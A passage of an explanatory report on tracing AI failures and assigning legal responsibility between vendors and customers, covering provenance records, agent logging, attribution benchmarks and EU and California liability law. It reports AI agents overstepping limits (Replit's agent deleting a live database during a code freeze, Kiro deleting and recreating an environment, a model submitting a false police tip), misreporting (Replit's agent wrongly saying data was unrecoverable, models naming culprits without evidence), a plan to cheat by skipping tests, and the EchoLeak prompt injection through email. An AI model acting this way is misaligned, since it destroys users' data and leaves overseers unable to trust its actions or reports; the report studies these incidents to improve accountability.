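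In a dispute, this could show whether a model's new behavior came from the customer's training at all. But different text can make a feature look different even when the model hasn't changed. As a remedy, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes training the autoencoder in stages on different pairings of the two models with the two kinds of data, an approach similar to the four-model comparison.

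The main obstacle for customers is access to the weights, which all these methods need in practice because they use the activations of both models. OpenAI could compare versions of GPT-4o because it owns the model. A customer of its fine-tuning service supplies a dataset and gets back an endpoint, so it would have to ask OpenAI to make the comparison and trust the result. Customers that fine-tune open-weight models can make the comparison themselves if they have the expertise.

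### Records of a model's origin

All these comparisons depend on knowing exactly which data, settings and base model went into each version. Several kinds of provenance record can establish this.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing system Sigstore calculates a model file's hash and signs it, which ties the file to an identity. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. SLSA, a software security framework, covers an earlier step. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its records include who built a piece of software, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the components it depends on.

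CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for machine-readable inventories of software components, and both now have fields for AI. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX to cover datasets and the intermediate products of training.

| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Whether two training runs used an identical file | Whether the contents are correct, or how much two files differ |
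| Training settings and seed | How to repeat the run | Whether a setting caused the behavior |
| Dated base-model name | Which model the customer started from | What the vendor's own training put into that model |
| Signed model file | Who signed it, and whether anyone has altered it since | Whether the model is safe, or which site distributed it |
| SLSA build record | What went into the build and who ran it | How the result reached the customer |
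| CycloneDX or SPDX inventory | Which components the publisher declared | How those components affect each other |

For the hospital's four models, dataset hashes would prove that the "old data" were the same in both versions, but they would not explain the interaction, because records of separate components cannot show the effect of combining them.

A valid signature can also give false reassurance. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but not the prompt templates and configuration files, which people frequently change afterwards. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would reveal these changes.

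*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that general software projects such as Kubernetes and the Python package index PyPI use Sigstore in production, but this doesn't show that model publishers use it. AI inventories are less widely used, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes to limited awareness, immature tools, competing standards and the manual work of keeping inventories up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software inventories of any kind.

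*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, the largest study so far, examined whether publishers provide enough information to fill such an inventory. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, using only what the site provided about each one.

| Information | Share of inventories that contain it |
|---|---|
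| Name and version | 100% |
| License | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance) | 25% |
| Information about training | 0% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

The zero for training information is probably due as much to the tool as to the publishers, since several other fields, including intended use, were also empty for every model. But even going by the figure for datasets, someone who fine-tuned one of these models usually could not have learned from its inventory what an earlier publisher had trained it on. The sample also excludes models with 100 downloads or fewer, whose documentation may well be worse.

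Automatic recording would avoid gaps like those in Boston's change log. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen as a tool that produces a signed inventory during training, including hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. Most mainstream training platforms put ease of use ahead of this kind of verification, according to *AIBoMGen*. For now, customers that fine-tune a model should themselves save the dataset, its hash, the settings and the base model's dated name, especially because some laws may treat a customer that modifies a model as its provider.

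## Agents and the records needed to explain their actions

Records of a model's origin don't cover what happens after deployment, when an agent can delete a database or place an order. Explaining such an action also requires knowing what the agent had read, what it had permission to do and whether anyone approved the step. In two disputes in 2025 and 2026, the parties disagreed about these points. Each dispute began with a destructive action rather than a lasting behavior change, but finding the cause of either requires the same records.

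### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using it in a 12-day experiment, according to NDTV. The software was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change it, and Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change first. On July 18 he wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze" and that it had deleted the entire database (post reproduced in SFist, 2025).

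The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, and he wrote in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback function had worked. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident database, nevertheless describes the loss as permanent.

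Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20 that an agent in development had deleted data from the live (production) database and that this "should never be possible". He offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode to let users discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

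In his post, Lemkin attributes the data loss to the agent's failure to follow instructions. Masad, in his reply, attributes it to the platform, which let a development agent reach live data. Both were causes by Thompson's test, because the data would have survived if either had been different. Masad's explanation is more useful for prevention, because separate databases protect the data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Replit supplied both the agent and its access, so it could accept responsibility before it knew why the agent had acted as it did.

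Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This answer is weak evidence because a language model generates an account of its own conduct the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. An investigator would have to check the answer against a log of the commands the agent ran.

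### The interruption at AWS

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. In early 2026, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers let Kiro make changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report on the cause.

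Amazon responded on its news blog that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to The Stack, Amazon said the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The same article quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

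Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the extent of the trouble. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, and that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing" service, so there may have been a second incident that customers never saw.

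| Explanation | Where it puts the cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin: the agent ignored a code freeze | The model and its instructions | The full instructions and the agent's actions in order |
| Masad: a development agent could delete live data | The platform's permissions | The agent's access rights on that day |
| The Amazon employee: engineers let the agent work alone | Approvals | Who approved the change, if anyone |
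| Amazon: the engineer's role was too broad | The customer's configuration | The role's settings and their history |

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. A person with the same role could indeed have done the same damage. But broad permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro chose it over a smaller repair, and Amazon has published no evidence that an engineer would have made the same choice.

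After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions before then, with no peer review required. Requiring peer review makes sense under either explanation, so the change doesn't show which one Amazon's investigators believed.

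Amazon was both Kiro's vendor and, through AWS, its customer. Calling the cause a user error protects the product's reputation but blames the staff who configured the access. If another company had been running Kiro, Amazon would have been blaming a customer, and that customer would have needed its own records to respond.

### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents involving AI agents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors, such as the training data, the system prompt and the code around the model, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular case. Both can lead to cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out an action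 incorrectly. The term "cognitive errors" covers only visible mistakes and does not assume a humanlike mind.

Most of these factors can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant becomes an agent that can look up laboratory results and order blood tests. Each of the hypothetical changes in this table could alter its behavior.

| What changes | Possible effect | Who might have changed it |
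|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The laboratory tool's new description promises "current results", so the agent orders fewer new tests | The laboratory system's vendor |
| Permissions | The agent can no longer open kidney results and refers more questions to a pharmacist | Hospital IT staff |
| Memory | The agent saves one doctor's preference for low doses and applies it to other doctors' patients | A user, without meaning to |
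| Retrieved content | Search starts to return an outdated guideline first | Whoever added or removed documents |
| Harness setting | A lower limit on steps ends the work before the agent checks for drug interactions | The assistant's vendor |

Some of these effects come and go, so they look like random variation. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a person's order history but sometimes exceeds its lookup limit and gives generic advice instead. The tool's error messages would explain the difference, but saved answers alone would not.

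Retrieved text can also contain instructions from an outsider. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The attack required no change by the vendor or the customer. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but its public notices left out details of how and why the agent had complied. Ezell and colleagues could therefore explain the causes only tentatively, and they list the logs needed for a firmer explanation.

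### The record an investigator needs

The next table lists the minimum record for one action, combining the paper's recommendations with the permissions and approvals at issue in the AWS dispute. The last column draws on OpenTelemetry, an open framework that many companies' software can use to log operations in a common format. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for recording how an agent is created and run.

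| Field | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | In OpenTelemetry's agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model or its settings had changed | The model company, and the vendor if it saves the name | Included if available |
| Instructions | What the vendor, customer and user had told the agent to do | Each party holds the part it wrote | Optional |
| Tool definitions | Which tools the model could choose and how their descriptions read | The vendor and the tools' makers | Optional, and not recommended by default |
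| Permissions | What the agent's account could read, change or delete | The customer's IT staff or cloud host | No field |
| Inputs | Which messages, documents and tool results reached the model | The vendor's harness and the customer's data systems | Optional |
| Actions | Which commands ran, in what order and with what result | The vendor and the system that received the commands | Optional as text, with a separate record for each tool call |
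| Approvals | Who agreed to the action, and what that person saw | Whoever runs the approval screen | No field |

No single party holds the whole record, so the entries need shared identifiers and timestamps before anyone can put them in order. They also have to describe the situation when the agent acted. If an administrator narrows an overly broad role the day after an incident, the current settings will look harmless.

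Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of each tool before and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They would keep the reasoning the model writes before acting, which in one evaluation revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it can suggest a cause but not prove it.

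OpenTelemetry's common field names should make it easier to combine a vendor's logs with a customer's, but they are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. According to Greptime (2026), an earlier version replaced the separate record of each message with three combined fields because long conversations produced too many entries. Software built for the old format keeps using it unless someone switches it, so one company's logs may contain both formats.

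The optional fields matter more than the names, because a company that accepts the defaults will know which model it asked for and how many tokens it used, but not what the agent read or wrote. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps using 312 artificial records of agents at work, 216 of which contained a planted fault. In each faulty record, one component selected a reference to the wrong item, and the mistake became visible only several steps later. The study tested whether five leading language models could detect the failure and find its origin.

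With the full record, the models found the exact step where the failure began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. Almost all their answers named a later symptom. The test is hard on OpenTelemetry because Zhu and Pu used a conservative set of fields, and the optional ones could hold much of the missing text. The main lesson is probably that the record's content matters, since every model's accuracy at finding the step fell to zero when Zhu and Pu hid only which item the agent had selected.

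### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Complete records cost money to keep and can contain private information. A hospital agent's inputs include patients' names and test results, and OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain personal data. Some customers therefore want their vendor to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after a detected violation of its policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers an agreement to store no data at all. A customer with such an agreement has these records only if it keeps its own logs.

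A thirty-day retention period would have been far too short for most of the Boston alerts. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending the period once somebody reports a problem, and keeping records longer from the start for agents that can spend money or handle sensitive material. Some laws also set a minimum. Rerunning a request later is a poor substitute for a log because the answer can differ.

Storage grows quickly because a harness typically sends the conversation so far back to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, saving every complete input takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens, while saving only the additions takes 100,000. The smaller log is enough if the harness never removes anything, but the Claude Code fault of 2026 deleted old reasoning at every turn. An investigator who rebuilt those inputs from the additions would have restored the text whose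 absence caused the problem. A log of additions must also record deletions.

Vendors also need to protect their system prompts and harness code, which can be valuable to competitors. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and giving investigators of serious cases supervised access to the full system. This is a fair compromise for a regulator, but a small customer in a contract dispute may have no right to such an investigation. Ezell and colleagues add that legal uncertainty discourages record-keeping, because a company may not know what liability its own documents could create.

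### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Even with complete logs, somebody has to read them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this work. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. One might browse the web, for example, while another writes code. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and its decisive step:

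decisive step = earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

This is Thompson's test with a rule for choosing among several causes. The experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. A model's score on this dataset therefore measures its agreement with experts who also found the task difficult.

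Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It named the correct agent most often when shown the whole log (53.5%, against about 21% for random guesses), and the correct step most often when shown one step at a time (14.2%, against about 12%). Accuracy on the step fell almost to zero in the longest logs, which ran to 130 steps. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one system, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A vendor could use these patterns to decide what to improve, but neither vendors nor customers should rely on a single answer about one incident.

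*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from several newer models on part of the same dataset. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a method that maps which earlier steps each step took information from. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent left one film out of a comparison at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA traced the error back to step 16, as the experts had.

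| Model and study | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA, Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA, Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |

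The 82.1% is less certain than it looks because it probably comes from only 28 logs. All the scores for the longer logs are multiples of 1/28, and with 28 logs, a single answer changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

The 80.3% comes from an easier test, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each case in it began as a successful run and failed after an error was inserted. This makes the correct answer much more certain than an expert's judgment, but planted errors seem easier to find. Without DeFA, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% in the original dataset. Disputes between vendors and customers are more like the original dataset, because nobody planted the error.

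Accuracy also depends on how complete the records are. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with the agents' inputs and configurations as well as their outputs. An AI investigator named the right step in 30% of cases with the complete record, but in only 17% with the outputs alone. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

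Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently, which could change the outcome of a dispute. Suppose a vendor's agent invents a drug interaction and the hospital's checking step approves the answer. Under the Who&When definition, the vendor's agent is responsible because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking step, because the error was still recoverable until then. A contract that relies on automated attribution should therefore specify which definition applies. It also has to specify how an agent's mistakes are assigned to companies, because an "agent" in these studies is a software component that may combine one party's model with the other's permissions.

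An AI investigator may also name a culprit when the evidence doesn't identify one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of records that looked identical but had different planted origins, so the only right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. In the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Asking the models to first rule out alternative origins reduced the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no difference to the other two. Before accepting an AI investigator's finding, a vendor or customer could give the investigator a record with the decisive evidence removed and see whether it still names a culprit.

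### A false tip that took two months to report

All these methods start after somebody has noticed a failure. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes unintended actions that its models took on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of such actions minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 coverage.

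Attribution should have been easier here than at Replit or AWS, because Anthropic both made and used the model. Anthropic later connected the tip to its model, so the necessary evidence had presumably existed since July. The police had the tip but no obvious way of knowing that an AI had written it. An outside customer in Anthropic's position, relying on a vendor that deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days, might have found the tip only after the vendor had deleted its copy.

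An organization can't practically read every log, but it can have a person promptly review the few actions that reach outsiders or are hard to undo, such as submitting a form, sending a payment or deleting data. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Replit's separation of databases, this restriction protects outsiders even when nobody is reading the logs.

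## When a change shifts legal responsibility

After an investigation finds what changed, someone must repair the system and compensate anyone it harmed. The law assigns both duties, and some changes move them from the vendor to the customer. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes liability frameworks as immature for models that drift or that vendors update silently. Two European Union laws cover changes after a sale in some detail. The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines when an injured person can claim compensation.

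### Which rules already apply

The EU AI Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and systems in regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties in July 2026, days before many of them would have taken effect, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

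| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products first sold or used after December 8, 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems with sensitive purposes | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

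A high-risk system already on the market when the legal duties for such systems take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Because the exemption depends on design, drift alone would probably not end it, however inaccurate the system became. A vendor therefore has a reason to keep an old model in place or to describe an update as minor.

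### When a customer becomes the provider

In the AI Act, the provider is the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses the system in its professional work. The vendor is normally the provider and the customer is normally the deployer, but the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the Act's current text, lists three ways a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The examples in the table are invented.

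| What the customer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A hospital group gives its clinics a purchased diagnostic tool under the group's brand |
| Substantially modifies a system that remains high-risk | A clinic retrains the tool, and the vendor's accuracy tests no longer apply to it |
| Changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | An employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants |

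The second case depends on what counts as a substantial modification. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change after the sale that the provider did not plan for in its original safety assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. The same fine-tuning could therefore make one customer a provider and not another, depending on what each vendor's assessment covered. The instructions for use must list the changes the provider planned, much as an FDA change control plan lists planned modifications, so a customer can check the list before training.

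When a customer becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Act has specified that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where relevant. The amendment also added fines for vendors that don't cooperate. However, a vendor doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the table could then have all of a provider's duties without any right to the vendor's documents.

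Companies that supply a model or component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

### Duties to keep logs and investigate

Once the high-risk rules apply, providers and deployers will have separate duties for noticing and explaining a change.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
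|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from the system's use | Follow the instructions for monitoring, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Risk to health, safety or rights | Investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer that reported the risk | Tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use |
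| Serious incident, such as a death | Report it to the authorities | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

The duty to investigate is the most useful for attribution because it requires the vendor to look for the cause with the customer instead of closing the complaint after checking its own layer. But it applies only if the system presents a risk as the Act defines it and the vendor knows about that risk. A dosing assistant would probably qualify if it became dangerous, but not if it only became less helpful.

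The Act's logging rules leave gaps. The amiodarone fault in Boston lasted more than three years, so logs from its first months could have been deleted long before anyone noticed it. Each party has to keep only the logs it controls, which may leave out records held by the company that hosts the model. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Other systems must record events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, and a vendor could argue that this doesn't require saving everything the model read.

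### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer that fine-tunes one of these models can become the provider of a new model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens if the customer significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of calculations that training requires.

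Customers often don't know how many calculations were used to train the original model, because many vendors keep the number secret. Customers can then use a fixed threshold, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. A customer whose modification exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for that modification.

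A standard approximation shows how far an ordinary fine-tune is from the limit:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a vendor trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A clinic then fine-tunes it with three passes over 6,000 of its pharmacists' replies, each 500 tokens long, for a total of nine million tokens.

| | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
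| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The clinic's fine-tune | 9 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The clinic would have to repeat its fine-tuning more than 550,000 times to reach a third of the original compute, and about 8,800 times to reach the lower fixed threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

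But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. The insecure-code dataset that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned had only 6,000 examples, the same as the number of replies the clinic has. Schreiber and Goldstein greatly reduced that misalignment by lowering the learning rate, which doesn't affect compute. Conversely, a company could exceed the threshold by training a model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and hardly change how it answers a dosing question.

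The threshold is still a sensible way to decide who documents a model, though it would be a bad way to decide who caused a fault. A company can calculate compute before it releases a model, but nobody can test every behavior in advance. A small clinic would also gain little from writing the documentation the Act requires of a model provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so the one-third figure is a presumption rather than a strict limit.

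The threshold also applies only to modifications by other companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further development of a model by its original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A vendor can therefore change a model's behavior considerably without legally creating a new model. A customer whose changes fall below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because that rule has no compute threshold.

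Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 coverage. The European Union's amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office powers over many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office can demand access and explanations and order a company to keep data and documents. An early order could save logs that the company would otherwise delete. The office's new powers don't cover AI in medical devices, which national authorities supervise.

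### Liability for software that changes after the sale

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product. According to its explanatory text, this includes software supplied as an online service, and the provider of an AI system is the system's manufacturer.

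Under the EU directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for harm such as injury, medically recognized psychological damage or the loss of private property. An EU charity in NEDA's position could not use the directive to recover its own losses from the vendor, but a user whose eating disorder worsened might have a claim.

The directive limits the defense that the manufacturer changed nothing. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or a missing safety update. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. A vendor could therefore be liable for not updating a model that became unsafe because patients or equipment had changed.

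Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the system. In a case like Aberdeen's, this would count against an AI vendor that had ignored upgrades to X-ray machines. However, a patient could not win merely by showing that a newer version of a breast-screening AI is more accurate, because the existence of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Manufacturers can also escape liability in most cases if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the directive lets countries remove this defense.

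A customer can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The customer is not liable if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. This exception is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because training can alter weights throughout the network and nobody can easily identify which part produced an error such as a wrong dose.

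DataGuidance notes that a product counts as newly supplied when a software update substantially modifies it. An assistant sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive if an update substantially modifies it in 2027, though no court has yet had the chance to confirm this.

If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost under national law. No contract can limit what the patient receives, so a hold harmless clause can only determine which company pays in the end.

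### How a missing log could affect a case

Patients normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This can be very difficult with AI because the vendor holds most of the evidence. The European Union's directive therefore lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. For example, a patient who received an overdose on an assistant's advice could request the log of that conversation. The directive also sets out when courts are to presume a defect.

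| What happened to the log | Likely effect on the patient's claim against the vendor |
|---|---|
| The vendor has it but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes that the assistant is defective |
| The vendor deleted it sooner than the AI Act allowed | The court may presume a defect, if the logging rule exists to protect against this kind of harm |
| The vendor deleted it lawfully after six months | The deletion alone creates no presumption, but it helps the patient argue that proof is excessively difficult |
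| Only the clinic has it, and the patient has not sued the clinic | The directive's disclosure rule does not cover the clinic, so the patient has to rely on national law |

If a defect or a causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it, but only after the patient has shown that it is likely. To show this, the patient might use saved answers from before and after an update, or similar complaints from other clinics.

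The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, but may need the missing log to do so. The log might show, for example, that the assistant asked about kidney function and the doctor skipped the question. Patients have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and claims normally expire ten years after the product's first sale. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act but lack the evidence to defend itself in court.

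### Australia and California

Where the law requires proof of fault, the clinician may be the easiest person to sue. *Where Does Responsibility Lie* (Prictor, 2022) applies Australian law to a hypothetical case based on a real software error in the United States. A drug database puts medicines that act as both alpha-blockers and beta-blockers in a separate class. The engineer who writes an alert wrongly assumes that the database also lists them under beta-blockers. The software therefore recommends a beta-blocker for a patient who already takes one of these medicines, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

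Prictor expects a court would probably find the clinician in breach of duty, because clinicians must use their own judgment and not simply follow the software. A negligence claim against the developer would be harder, since the patient's estate would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The clinician, who is best able to catch the error, would thus face more legal risk than the developer.

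California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the reply Matthias imagined from the elevator manufacturer, whose machine had changed its own parameters since the sale.

The bill still lets a vendor blame the customer's fine-tuning data or a customer blame the vendor's update, which is the usual argument between them. A defendant can dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. The bill contains no formula for dividing fault, no duty to keep logs and no presumption for cases where evidence is missing. The injured person still has to prove the claim under ordinary law.

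### A clinic's assistant after a base-model update

Suppose a private clinic in the EU buys a dosing assistant in January 2027. The assistant is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The clinic uses the vendor's fine-tuning service to train it on 6,000 replies from pharmacists. In October 2028 the vendor replaces the base model and trains the new one on those replies plus the latest year's. The assistant then asks about kidney function less often, and a patient with kidney disease receives an overdose. As in the earlier comparison of four models, the new base model and the new replies each do little harm alone, and most of the problem comes from combining them.

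| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clinic the provider of a general-purpose model? | Settled in practice: no | Its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute |
| Does the Product Liability Directive apply? | Settled: yes | The vendor sold the software after December 8, 2026 |
| Can the vendor argue that the defect arose after the sale? | Settled: no | Its own update contributed to the defect |
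| Does a liability cap in the clinic's contract limit the patient's claim? | Settled: no | The directive forbids such limits |
| Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the assistant? | Arguable, probably yes | The new base model may be a significant design change |
| Is the clinic now the assistant's provider? | Arguable, probably not | It depends on whether the vendor planned for this fine-tuning |
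| Is the clinic now a manufacturer? | Arguable, probably not | The vendor consented to the fine-tuning |
| How do the vendor and the clinic divide the cost? | Arguable | National law and their contract decide |

On the high-risk duties, replacing the base model is hard to describe as a minor change in design, because the model produces every answer. The vendor could still argue that the assistant has the same purpose, screens and inputs as in 2027.

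The clinic also has the better argument about who counts as the manufacturer. A modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. Here, the vendor sold the fine-tuning service and did the retraining itself. The vendor could object that it never agreed to unsafe data, but the same replies in that data would have caused little trouble with the old base model. If the clinic had downloaded an open-weight model and built the assistant alone, the clinic would probably be the manufacturer.

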